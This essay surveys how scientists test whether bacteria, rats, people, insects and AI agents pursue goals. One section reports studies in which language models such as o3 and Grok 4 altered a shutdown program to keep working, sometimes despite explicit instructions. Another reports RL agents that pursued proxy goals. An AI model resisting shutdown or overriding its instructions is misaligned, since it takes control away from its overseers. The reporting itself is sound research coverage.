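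Persistence also depends on what a system can sense. Lee and McShea imagine a blindfolded person in a large field, looking for a pizza in an open box. The person can smell it only within ten metres and wanders at random further out. Suppose 450 of 900 moves outside that distance are good, and 90 of 100 inside it. Counting all moves together gives a persistence of 0.08, which describes the person badly in both areas. Counting the two areas separately gives 0 outside and 0.8 inside. Lee and McShea therefore suggest dividing the field into rings and calculating persistence for each.

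Their measure of plasticity is

Q = 1/S

S is the slope of a line relating the length of the route to the starting distance from the goal. If starting 10, 20 and 30 metres away leads to typical routes of 20, 40 and 60 metres, S is 2 and plasticity is 0.5. A system that always goes straight to the goal has a plasticity of 1.

This is narrower than the usual idea of plasticity. Lee and McShea leave out whether a system can reach its goal from different places, because something wandering at random along a line or over a flat surface will eventually reach any point if nothing stops it. But their version can penalise a system for coping with an obstacle. Romeo would lower his score by walking round the wall, because the detour makes his route longer. Lee and McShea acknowledge that the measure should ideally account for the layout of the space, but leave that correction for later work.

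### Bacteria and a hidden heat source

For their first demonstration, Lee and McShea used recordings that other researchers had made of *E. coli* bacteria. The bacteria swam in a narrow channel where the concentration of a chemical attractant rose steadily towards one end. *E. coli* alternates between swimming straight and tumbling into a random new direction. Its straight runs are longer when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea noted each bacterium's position every half second and counted a move as good if it went up the gradient.

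Persistence was about 0.04 in most of the channel. In one stretch, 13,748 of 26,303 moves were good, which is 52.3%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With so many moves, even this slight bias is easy to detect, but its size depends on what counts as a move. Suppose the moves are independent and equal in length, and 52% of them are good. If an observer recorded the bacterium's position every fifty seconds instead of every half second, about two-thirds of the recorded moves would be good and persistence would be about 0.3, even though the bacterium moved in the same way. Scores are therefore comparable only when researchers divide the paths in comparable ways.

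To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea needed a goal that the bacteria could reach, so they used an imaginary line across the channel that the bacteria could swim over. Position 0 was the end of the channel with the most attractant. Plasticity was 0.714 with the line at position 300 and 0.502 with the line at position 100.

These scores look surprisingly high for a persistence of 0.04. If 52% of moves go forwards and 48% go backwards, and all are the same length, a bacterium gains on average only four steps in every hundred. Its route should be about twenty-five times as long as the distance it has to cover, which would make plasticity about 0.04 as well. Real bacteria don't take equal and independent steps, but much of the gap probably comes from how the routes were selected. Lee and McShea could use only bacteria that reached the line while the camera was following them, and these were likely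 to be the ones with the most direct routes. They acknowledge that this leaves out many long routes, but doubt that it biases the slope. That is hard to accept, because a bacterium that starts further away is more likely to be left out.

The second demonstration used one person and a metal plate with a 17-by-9 grid of points. Lee and McShea hid a heat source under the plate, and the person tried to find it with one finger, starting at the centre and moving along the grid lines. They repeated this forty times with the source in different places. On average, the person first felt the heat about four grid units (roughly ten centimetres) away.

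At distances of up to about twelve units, persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 and was highest close to the source. Between one and two units away, 89 of 136 moves (65%) were good, compared with about 38% expected by chance, so persistence was 0.44. Further away, the samples were small, and persistence varied from −0.24 in a band with ten moves to the maximum of 1 in a band with two.

The person also did better than chance well beyond the range of the heat. Lee and McShea attribute this mainly to a sensible way of searching. The person could see the edges of the plate and tended to turn back towards areas the finger had not yet explored, which often brought the finger closer to the source by accident. Positive persistence at those distances therefore does not mean that the source was guiding the movement.

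Plasticity was only 0.176, meaning that each additional unit of starting distance added more than five and a half steps to the typical route. The score was low partly because Lee and McShea measured starting distance in a straight line but measured the route in steps along the grid lines. A source four units across and three units up is five units away, but reaching it takes at least seven steps. Even someone who knew where the source was would therefore not always have earned a perfect score on this plate.

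### Scoring a supposed goal

Both measures require the researcher to know where the goal is before starting, a limitation that Lee and McShea acknowledge. For their bacteria, a line they had placed arbitrarily scored 0.714, higher than the line nearer to the strongest attractant. Any place that a system usually passes on its way to somewhere else can score well. The bacteria could not use the attractant as food, so it might be better to call it a cue than a goal, but the scores would be the same either way.

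The researchers also didn't disturb the system in the demonstrations to see how it would respond. Lee and McShea define persistence in terms of what a system does after a disturbance, but they hold that the nature and effect of the disturbance don't matter, because persistence can be understood as a tendency to move towards the goal from any point. This makes the measure easy to apply to existing recordings, but it gives up the advantage of an experiment. If the wheeled machine repeats its fixed movements from the usual mark, every move brings it closer to the plate and its persistence is 1. A leaf floating down a straight stream would get a perfect score for both persistence and plasticity if the bridge downstream were treated as its goal.

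Lee and McShea would not call the leaf goal-directed on that basis. They set no score above which a system has a goal, and they say that the numbers alone are not enough to decide this. They also advise researchers to correct for forces such as a current, but this requires deciding which influences are part of pursuing the goal and which interfere with it. For a bacterium attracted to both light and food, Lee and McShea treat whichever one they are not studying as interference.

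The measures are more useful when combined with a deliberate change to the situation. After moving the lamp away from the plate, an experimenter could score the wheeled machine's moves twice, once with the plate as the supposed goal and once with the lamp. If the machine headed for the lamp from twenty different starting points, it would score much better with the lamp as the goal. The scores would measure how well each guess fitted, and moving the lamp would allow them to distinguish the two guesses. The measures would not suit every goal or system. Lee and McShea exclude behaviour that aims to get away from something, such as a rabbit running from a fox, and systems that change a good deal during the test.

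### Does goal-directedness come in degrees?

Lee and McShea hope that measurement will also change how philosophers think about goals. In much of the earlier discussion, philosophers looked for conditions that every goal-directed system meets and nothing else does. Lee and McShea argue that goal-directedness is a matter of degree. Moths flying towards a light and people driving home after work seem to pursue their goals more or less strongly at different times. Persistence in the heat experiment also varied with distance instead of switching between 0 and 1.

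The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that success at pursuing a goal comes in degrees, while having one might still be all or nothing. How much the person knew about where to go varied, but they were trying to find the heat source throughout each run, even when the finger was too far away to feel it. Similarly, runners finish a race at different speeds, but this doesn't mean that some are more in the race than others. Lee and McShea leave room for this possibility, since they accept that somebody may find a threshold of persistence, or of both measures together, that separates systems with goals from those without.

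They also argue that goal-directedness has at least two partly independent components, much as there may be several kinds of intelligence. Their best support is a thought experiment about two people. One thinks constantly about the goal but zigzags towards it in tiny, inefficient steps. Nearly every step is good, so persistence is high, but the route is very long. The other mostly makes small movements unrelated to the goal and occasionally rushes straight at it. Few of this person's moves are good, but the route is short. The two measures can differ because persistence counts good moves regardless of how much progress each one makes.

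Lee and McShea see the same contrast in their results, since the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity while the person had the reverse. This is weaker support, because they warn against comparing the two sets of scores, which came from very different surroundings and different kinds of moves. If selection also raised the bacteria's plasticity, as seems likely, the contrast may come more from the recordings than from the bacteria. A better test would measure the same animal in the same arena under several conditions to see whether one score could change without the other.

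### Comparing a system with blind search

Later researchers have proposed other measures, some based on how well a supposed goal predicts a system's choices. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, measure how much effort a system saves compared with searching at random. They call this search efficiency and define it as

K = log₁₀(cost of blind search / cost of the system's search)

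Both searches must be measured in the same quantity, such as time or energy. If K is 0, the system does no better than chance. Each increase of 1 means that the system uses ten times less of that quantity relative to blind search. K therefore differs from Lee and McShea's plasticity, which compares a route with a perfect one.

Chis-Ciure and Levin calculate K for an amoeba that follows a chemical signal to food about 100 micrometres away, or ten times its own length. From measurements of how amoebas wander, they estimate that one moving at random would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to cover the distance. An amoeba following the signal takes about 100 seconds, which is 150 to 200 times faster and gives a K between 2.18 and 2.30. Another common formula for random movement halves the estimated time and reduces K to about 1.9 or 2.0. The result is fairly robust because both times are based on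 observations of moving amoebas.

Their other example has a much less certain baseline. When researchers put flatworms in a barium solution, the worms' heads disintegrated, but within 37 days they had grown new heads that could tolerate barium. About 2,700 gene transcripts were at different levels in the new heads than in normal ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm had to find the right combination of ten of these changes. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ such combinations. Even if 100,000 stem cells each tried a new one every thirty hours, trying them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. Comparing that time with 37 days gives a K of about 21.

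Chis-Ciure and Levin call this estimate conservative, but nobody observed a worm searching through combinations of ten genes. If the right combination involved five changes instead of ten, the same calculation would give a K of less than 9, and the worm would seem nearly five trillion times less efficient without having done anything differently. They accept that K depends on how the researcher defines the possible states, the goal and the blind search, and they think one of K's merits is that it makes these choices explicit. Other researchers can check the choices for the amoeba by watching amoebas, but for the worm they would first have to find out how many genes must change and whether only one combination would work.

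## What have such tests found in animals and machines?

In 1930, D. A. Macfarlane tested whether rats learn a maze as a chain of muscle movements, each setting off the next, as many psychologists then thought. He trained rats to swim through a flooded maze to food, then raised the floor so that they had to wade. Rats that had learned only a chain of swimming strokes should have gotten lost, but after a brief disturbance, these rats kept taking the correct turns.

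This rules out a fixed series of muscle movements, but a rat could also have learned a list of turns, such as left and then right, and followed it by swimming or wading. Followers of the psychologist Edward Tolman tested for this by changing the starting place. Once a rat had learned to run to food from one point, they started it from another, where the usual turn would have led away from the food. The rats still reached the food, so they were heading for a place, but they may have gone there because they wanted the food or simply because going there had been rewarded before. To find out which, an experimenter has to change how much the rat wants the food.

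### The rat and the spoiled food

Psychologists call an action *goal-directed* if the animal does it because it expects and wants a certain outcome. A *habit* is an action that a familiar situation triggers whether or not the animal still wants the outcome. This definition of "goal-directed" is stricter than Nagel's, because a habit can also lead to the same end from different starting points. Watching a hungry rat press a lever for food won't show which kind of action it is, since the rat would press either way.

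Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two by making the food unpleasant, a treatment now known as *outcome devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned, and a control group an aversion to the free food, by letting the rats eat that food and making them ill with an injection of lithium chloride. When the rats could press the lever again, those that disliked the earned food pressed less than the controls.

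Both groups of rats had been ill, and a later test confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong. The groups differed in whether the food they disliked was the one that pressing produced. Comparison with the control group therefore lets the experimenter tell whether rats press less because they no longer want the food or because illness has left them weak or wary.

No food arrived during the test, an arrangement called *extinction*. If the pellets had kept coming, every press would have brought the rat something disgusting, and even a purely habitual animal could have learned from those bad results to press less. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. But all rats gradually stop pressing when no food comes, so the experimenter needs a control group to see the effect of the aversion.

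A later experiment shows how much this precaution matters. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained sixteen thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever for a drink of sugar solution. Half the rats learned the actions in the opposite order. Eight rats received lithium chloride straight after drinking the sugar, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to create much of an aversion. In a test without sugar, the rats with the aversion performed the second action less often than the other rats, but the first action just as often. When the sugar came back in a later session, the rats with the aversion soon cut back on both actions, so testing them only with sugar would have hidden the difference between the two actions.

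Balleine and colleagues think the first action did not change at once because a rat has to taste the sugar again to find out that it now dislikes it. In their second experiment, they made all the rats ill immediately after the sugar, then let half of them taste it again and gave the others water. Tasting the sugar again reduced the first action but made no difference to the second. They attribute the quick change in the second action to cues near the reward that had become linked with it, not to the rat's knowledge of what the action produced.

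If they are right, the test can mislead in both directions. A rat may keep working for a drink it would refuse because it hasn't yet discovered that it dislikes it, rather than out of habit. It may also stop an action close to the reward without weighing up the outcome. The psychologist Robert Rescorla disputed that rats need to taste the reward again, after finding that they cut back on lever pressing or chain pulling without doing so. Balleine and colleagues point out that his rats, unlike theirs in earlier studies, didn't have to push open a panel to reach the food. Pressing the lever or pulling the chain was therefore the last step before the reward, where the team would expect an immediate change.

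### Does practice create habits?

In 1982, Adams reported that the result depended on how much the rats had been trained. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once the pellets were unpleasant, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as rats that still liked them. An action that began as a way of getting food had apparently become a habit. A test result therefore applies to an action at a particular stage of training, and may change with more training.

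Long training doesn't always have this effect, even in rats. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, a review of research on habits, many studies have found that actions remain sensitive to the value of the outcome after extensive training. Rats seem to form habits most readily when they are trained with only one action and one reward, and they tend to remain goal-directed if they can choose between two actions during training.

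The evidence in people is weaker still. In 2009, the neuroscientist Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. After one day of training, people pressed less for that snack, but after three days they kept pressing. For years this was the only experiment that had shown that practice creates habits in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five attempts to produce the same effect, with 304 participants in total.

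| Task | People | Amount of practice | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | The experimenter disconnected the electrodes on one wrist |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | The experimenter removed one earpiece |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | Some coins now lost points |
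| Press a key for M&Ms or corn chips | 64 | 1 or 3 days | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| Press a key for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | 1 or 3 days | People ate as much of one snack as they wanted |

In all five experiments, people responded less for the outcome that had lost its value. In the shock experiment, they reduced their responses to the signal for the disconnected shock by 74% on average, and to the other signal by only 2%. But the amount of practice made no reliable difference. In the noise experiment, the group with 48 trials showed a hint of an effect, but the group with 96, which should have had the strongest habits, did not. The two snack experiments copied Tricomi's procedure closely. In the first, the three-day group had pressed the keys 8,642 times on average and the one-day group 1,897 times, yet the two groups adjusted equally well. The data from each of the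 last three experiments were about four times as likely if practice had no effect on sensitivity to the outcome's value as if it had one.

These failures don't show that people lack habits. Three days is a short time, and de Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit. People can also hold back a habit if they have time to think. Tricomi's participants may have been less able to do this because they lay in a brain scanner, which is noisy and may be stressful. However, when other researchers later tried to repeat her experiment in a scanner, they also found no effect of practice.

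Some participants in these experiments keep working for an outcome that should have lost its value. Teams led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera took this as a sign that a single day of training had already given most people a habit, so extra training could add little. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many of these people still wanted the snack. Participants don't have to eat the snacks immediately, so they might be saving them for later. They might also be trying to do well in the experiment or pressing a key because they are bored. In each case they would still be pursuing a goal, though a different one from the goal the experimenter tried to remove.

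They therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds, each worth money. After training, they told 107 students that one of the two would now reduce their earnings. The amount of practice again made no difference to how much people adjusted overall. A statistical analysis divided the students into 71 who adjusted strongly and 36 who adjusted less, though most of the latter still adjusted somewhat. Strong adjusters made up 40 of the 52 students with three days of training but only 31 of the 55 with one day. If training had built up a habit, the three-day group would have had the smaller share of strong adjusters.

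The 36 also rated the costly item as less unpleasant than the others did. Across all the students, those whose liking had shifted more tended to change their behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found weaker correlations, 0.20 and 0.28, when they reanalysed the data from the two earlier teams. Correlations of this size leave most of the differences between people unexplained, so some of the persistent pressing may still have been habit. But they show that an experimenter can't assume the treatment worked on everybody, and has to check that a person no longer wanted the outcome before calling their action a habit.

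Tests that change what an action does, rather than what its outcome is worth, have not revealed habits either. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports three experiments in which pressing a key at first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. People who had practiced for three days cut back on pressing as much as people who had practiced less.

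### The goose and the wasp

A greylag goose that sees an egg outside its nest stretches out its neck, puts its bill over the egg and rolls it back, moving the bill from side to side to keep the egg on course. The biologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who described the behaviour in 1938, found that the goose kept drawing its bill back to the nest when they took the egg away partway through, even though the movement could no longer achieve its apparent goal of getting the egg into the nest. Dewey's introductory psychology textbook describes the behaviour as a stereotyped movement that a specific stimulus sets off and that then runs to completion. Biologists call such a movement a *fixed action pattern*.

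When the egg is removed, the goose still completes the pull. This is good evidence that it doesn't need to feel the egg to do so, but weaker evidence that the egg never controlled the pull. Removing a target can make a system that corrects its errors look like one that merely completes a programme. *Fixed Action Pattern*, an online computer simulation of the goose, shows that a control system can also keep moving when the variable it controls suddenly disappears. A thermostat whose sensor sticks at a low reading likewise keeps the boiler running.

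Lorenz and Tinbergen noticed that the goose's side-to-side movements stopped when there was no egg to balance, so at least these movements depend on what the egg is doing. If the egg slips away during an ordinary retrieval, the goose settles back on the nest, notices the egg still lying outside and starts again. Each pull seems to be largely preset, but the goose keeps trying until the egg is back. These results are inconsistent with the idea that the goose steers every part of the movement towards the nest, but consistent with the idea that its behaviour as a whole serves to recover the egg.

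A digger wasp became an even more famous example of mindless routine. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to inspect the burrow before dragging the cricket in. The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that if he moved the cricket a short distance during the inspection, the wasp fetched it back to the entrance and went in to look again. He did this forty times with one wasp, and it repeated the inspection every time. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter popularised the story, and other writers regularly cite it as proof that insects behave rigidly.

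Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the observations behind the popular account, the last of them published in 1985, and found that the wasps do not normally repeat the routine endlessly. The findings were mixed from the start. Fabre found another colony whose wasps, after two or three repetitions, grabbed the cricket and dragged it straight in. The popular account leaves out the wasps that changed their behavior.

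Even forty repetitions would be ambiguous. The wasp recovered its cricket each time, as it would if it were trying to stock its burrow. It also repeated the inspection each time, but the experimenter made sure that doing so never got it to the next stage. Inspecting again might also be worthwhile if something can enter the burrow while the wasp is away. To separate rigid routine from caution, an experimenter could test whether wasps inspect less when the cricket has moved only a little or when they have been away for only a few seconds.

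### A game-playing agent and its coin

Researchers know what they rewarded a machine for, but the machine may pursue something else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, here a program that learns by trial and error, to play a simple video game. The agent ran and jumped past obstacles and received a reward for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level.

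Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in other places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Like moving the lamp away from the wheeled machine's charging plate, moving the coin away from the end of the level separated two things that had always been together.

The agent's skill with the obstacles rules out a simple inability to get through the level, but it may never have learned to recognise the coin, because it had no need to. That wouldn't be a permanent limit of the program, since agents that met the coin in other places in a small share of their training levels were much better at collecting it. The agent may also have been seeking the end of the level or merely moving right. Moving the coin couldn't distinguish between these because the end was always on the right.

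Rohin Shah and colleagues (2022) later found similar behaviour in an agent they trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert partner that it could follow. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and collected penalties. It had learned to follow its partner, which worked as well as knowing the order while the partner was reliable.

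These tests sometimes point to more than one goal. Ulisse Mini and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. This showed that the position of the cheese still influenced the agent, and examining its network helped explain how. Eleven channels tracked the position of the cheese, and by altering them the researchers could partly redirect the agent to other places.

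### Unable, or not trying?

A language model that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these by testing the abilities on their own first. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it with the formula

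GD = (A − B)/(C − B)

A is the model's average result on the task, B is the average result of acting at random, and C is the best average result achievable with the model's abilities. A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if they are poor and the result is bad, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It chooses from three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height, so averaging many readings gives a better estimate. With five blocks, two chosen at random make a tower 15 centimetres high on average. If a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17 centimetres but its towers average 16, its score is (16 − 15)/(17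 − 15), or 0.5.

To find C, Everitt and colleagues gave the model a separate task of only estimating the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of the tower task. Each simulation added errors from the separate task to the blocks' true heights, chose the two blocks that now appeared tallest, and recorded their true heights. The average across simulations is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully in the tower task as it does in the separate task.

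In the first of three more tasks, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close to equal in height as possible. In the second, it also had to build the towers, move by move, while the program replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. Outside interference and distractions like these test for persistence. The last task combined the earlier ones, so the model had to measure, plan and build.

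In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since overtaken by newer ones. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the tasks that involved measuring was small enough that it may have been chance. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements. It didn't take them, and the towers it built were not the best available.

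Models with strong abilities did not always use them fully. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the only task, but they did no better than the other models when they also had to work out the arrangement. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes in that larger task, but scored very high because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. The longer text in the larger tasks didn't explain the drop in performance.

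Another task was closer to the situation of the sparrows Russell watched, whose nest was repeatedly swept away. A tower of fifteen blocks collapsed once the model had built it to a certain height, and the model could start again or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, models that scored higher on the main tasks were more likely to rebuild. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed far below what its measuring ability allowed.

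The formula depends heavily on C. If a model is also careless when it estimates a single block, C will be too low and the score too high. Everitt and colleagues have to assume that short tasks demand less commitment than long ones. They also assume that the model understands how the steps fit together, since otherwise a failure to plan would look like a failure to try. They read the records and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although in the two-tower tasks the models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. They left out runs in which a model, usually a smaller one, failed to finish within a reasonable number of steps. If some of those models had stopped trying, their scores are too high.

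A model with a low score may still have a goal. The score measures how well the model pursues the goal in the prompt, and the model may be giving weight to something else. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or to finish promptly, and either would make it less likely to measure the same block a tenth time. Everitt and colleagues compare this to the way people and animals balance an explicit goal against saving energy. To check, an experimenter could reduce the number of steps that measuring takes, for example by letting the model request fifty readings with one command. If it then measured carefully, the earlier shortfall was probably due to the extra steps and not to the lack of a goal involving the tower.

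### Models that resisted shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, an American non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave language models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next problem. Some models altered the shutdown program and kept working. When the prompt told OpenAI's o3 to allow the shutdown, it did this in 7 of 100 runs, and it did so more often without that instruction.

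Some commentators interpreted this as self-preservation. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the prompt was ambiguous, because it contained instructions both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent this. When they added that allowing the shutdown took priority, none of the models they tested interfered with it.

Palisade replied by testing more models and more wordings. Clearer and more emphatic instructions changed how often models interfered with shutdown, but some, including Grok 4, still interfered when instructed not to. In some conditions the rate reached 97%. Rates also depended on how strongly the prompt suggested that the model's survival was at stake, for example by adding that it would never run again. Models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers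 put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

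## Does passing the test show a goal or only a return to equilibrium?

A marble in a bowl passes several of the tests for a goal. It reaches the bottom from any starting place on the side and rolls back after a push in any direction. If somebody tilts the bowl, the lowest point moves and the marble follows it. A pendulum also comes back to rest at its lowest point after a gust of wind. Yet few people would say that either object has a goal.

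Both settle into an *equilibrium*, a state in which the forces on a thing balance, so that it stays there unless something disturbs it. Such cases are very common, and Bedau calls the task of excluding them the equilibrium problem. A room with a broken boiler returns to the outdoor temperature whether a fire has warmed it or a block of ice has cooled it. An experimenter who knew nothing about heating might conclude that the room's goal was to reach the outdoor temperature. Nagel admitted that plasticity and persistence are present in "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored".

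### Nagel's definition and the steam engine

Nagel's formal definition is easiest to follow with one of his own examples, a steam engine with a Watt governor. The engine turns a spindle that carries two hinged arms with weights on the ends. The faster the spindle turns, the further the arms swing out, and as they do so a linkage partly closes the steam valve. The engine then gets less steam and slows down. As Tugby sets it out, the definition applies in five steps:

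1. Choose a system S, its surroundings E and a supposed goal state G. Here S is the engine with its governor, and G is the driving wheel turning at, say, 100 revolutions a minute. G has to be distinctive of the system and not a state it happens to be in.
2. List the parts that affect whether S is in G, and give each one a variable for its state. For the engine, these include the steam pressure, the spread of the arms and the opening of the valve. The values of all the variables together describe S at a given moment.
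3. Start with S in G and find a *primary variation*, which would take S out of G on its own. A rise in pressure might speed the wheel up to 120 revolutions if the valve didn't move.
4. See whether the other variables change so that S is in G at some later time, or at least heading back towards it. The arms swing out, the valve partly closes, and the wheel slows to about 100 again.
5. Find the range of primary variations for which this happens. If the pressure falls too low, the wheel will slow down even with the valve wide open, and the governor can do nothing more.

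Another variable represents outside disturbances. For example, when a saw driven by the engine comes out of the log, the load drops, and the engine would race without the governor. He also held that a system is more goal-directed the wider the range of variations it can compensate for.

The marble meets this definition too. A push changes its position, which would take it out of G for good if nothing else changed. But the bowl is steeper at the new position, so a force now pushes the marble back towards the bottom. The range extends to the rim of the bowl.

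### Directive correlation

Gerd Sommerhoff had already described a similar pattern, *directive correlation*, in *Analytical Biology* (1950). One example is an automatic gun that tracks an aeroplane. The plane's course just before the gun fires affects both where the gun points and where the plane will be when the shell arrives. If the plane had been flying further north, the gun would have pointed further north and still hit it, but if the gun had pointed north while the plane flew south, it would have missed.

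A system's response and the conditions it has to meet are directively correlated if an earlier circumstance affects both and, over a range of such circumstances, they change together in a way that leads to the same outcome. Mismatched pairs of response and conditions must also fail to produce that outcome. Perturbation tests look for this pattern. If a gun hits a plane once, the match between the gun's aim and the plane's course could be a coincidence. By sending the plane along different courses, the experimenter can find out whether the aim changes to match.

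The marble is a problem here as well. Its release point determines both its position and the force on it, and from every position that force leads it to the bottom. To exclude such cases, Sommerhoff required the response and the conditions to be independent in some sense, and Nagel took up the idea.

### Must the variables be independent?

Nagel required that, within limits, each variable could have any value at a given moment, whatever the values of the others. The marble seems to fail this requirement, because under the laws of motion its position determines the force on it. The engine seems to meet it. If a mechanic unhitches the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any spread, since no known law of nature connects the two.

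Nagel did not make clear which variables have to be independent, so Bedau tries several possibilities. If any two variables that affect the behaviour count, the requirement excludes an ideal pendulum but not one that hangs from a rubber band, because the band's length changes with the temperature, which gravity doesn't determine. Most real pendulums have some complication of this kind. If two independent forces have to restore the end state, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies, because gravity and magnetism both pull it back. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles that regulate the water in a mammal's blood, since each responds to the water and neither responds to the other.

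A more natural reading is that the restoring forces must be independent of the disturbing ones, but in a working goal-directed system they are not. The valve closes because the engine has sped up, and the more the engine speeds up, the further it closes. Nagel therefore revised the requirement so that the forces must be independent except for the balance the system itself creates. The unhitched governor was meant to show this. Without the linkage the balance disappears, so it came from the system's structure and not from the laws of nature alone.

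Bedau answers that if we smash the bowl, the marble no longer returns to the same place, so the bowl's structure was responsible for the balance, just as the linkage was in the engine. Nagel could reply that the laws of motion fix the force on the marble at every point once the shape of the bowl is given, but the same laws fix how far the valve closes at every speed once the linkage is given. The comparison holds even when the structure is wrong. A linkage connected backwards opens the valve whenever the speed increases, so the engine races, and a marble balanced on an upside-down bowl rolls away at the slightest push.

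Independence also depends on which laws people know. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, reports that Nagel accepted this as an honest admission about the state of science. In 1961 Nagel had left open whether there is always an objective basis for distinguishing systems with goals from systems without them. He pointed out that people before Newton thought falling stones and rising smoke were heading for their natural places, and that this view changed as physics improved.

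Bedau rejects the suggestion that an end state is a goal if people take an interest in it. Undiscovered forms of life presumably have goals that interest nobody, and caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl doesn't give the marble a goal. He thinks the whole approach fails because it tries to describe goals without reference to value. If he is right, perturbation tests can't establish on their own that a system has a goal, since they show which state it returns to but not whether that state is good for anything.

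### Feedback and a supply of energy

Other philosophers have tried to exclude the marble by requiring negative feedback. Fred Adams in 1979 and Roger Faber in 1986 developed this idea from the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. The governor's arms respond to the engine's speed and correct it, while the marble has nothing that senses how far it is from the bottom. Tugby thinks this requirement is compatible with Nagel's, because it is hard to think of a feedback system whose variables are not independent in Nagel's sense.

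Measuring how strongly a thing resists disturbance is not enough to detect feedback. Imagine a block held in place by a weak spring of stiffness k. A steady push of force F moves it by F/k. If somebody adds a second spring fifty times as stiff, the same push moves the block by only

F/(k + 50k) = (F/k)/51

A control system with a gain of 50 also reduces the effect of a disturbance to one fifty-first. An observer who measured only the push and the movement couldn't tell the spring from the control system.

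Interfering with the signal a system uses can help distinguish pursuit of a goal from a return to equilibrium, as when Powers covered the cursor. A spring uses no signal, so it would pull just as hard if the experimenter wrapped it, darkened the room or muffled every sound.

The marble and the engine also get their energy from different sources. Whoever pushes the marble up the side of the bowl supplies the energy for its return, whereas the engine burns coal. *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2022) uses this difference when it treats a goal as a "far-from-equilibrium attractor". An attractor is a state, or a repeating pattern of states, that a system moves towards from a range of starting points. It is far from equilibrium if the system needs a continual flow of energy to stay there. The bottom of the bowl is an attractor, but not a far-from-equilibrium one, because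 the marble needs no energy to stay there.

An observer can test whether a system depends on a supply of energy by cutting off that supply. The engine stops without coal, and the room goes cold when the boiler has no fuel. This test excludes marbles, pendulums and springs, as well as the room with the broken boiler. But a candle flame passes, because it recovers its shape after a draught and goes out without wax. So does a hurricane, which draws its energy from warm, moist air rising from the sea. Anyone who finds it absurd to say that a flame has a goal will need a further requirement.

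### Does the observer have to look inside?

Independence and feedback both concern how a system's parts are connected, so requiring either seems to undo the 1943 programme of ignoring a system's insides. Tugby cites the philosopher Justin Garson, who calls these added requirements a "mechanistic" turn.

Independence is the harder of the two to check from outside. Nagel's procedure requires someone to find the governor, recognise it as a separate part and disconnect it. An observer who can vary only the load on the engine will see that the speed hardly changes, but can't tell from this whether a linkage, a heavy flywheel or something else is responsible. A flywheel only delays a change in speed, so the observer could rule it out by waiting, but other explanations might be harder to rule out.

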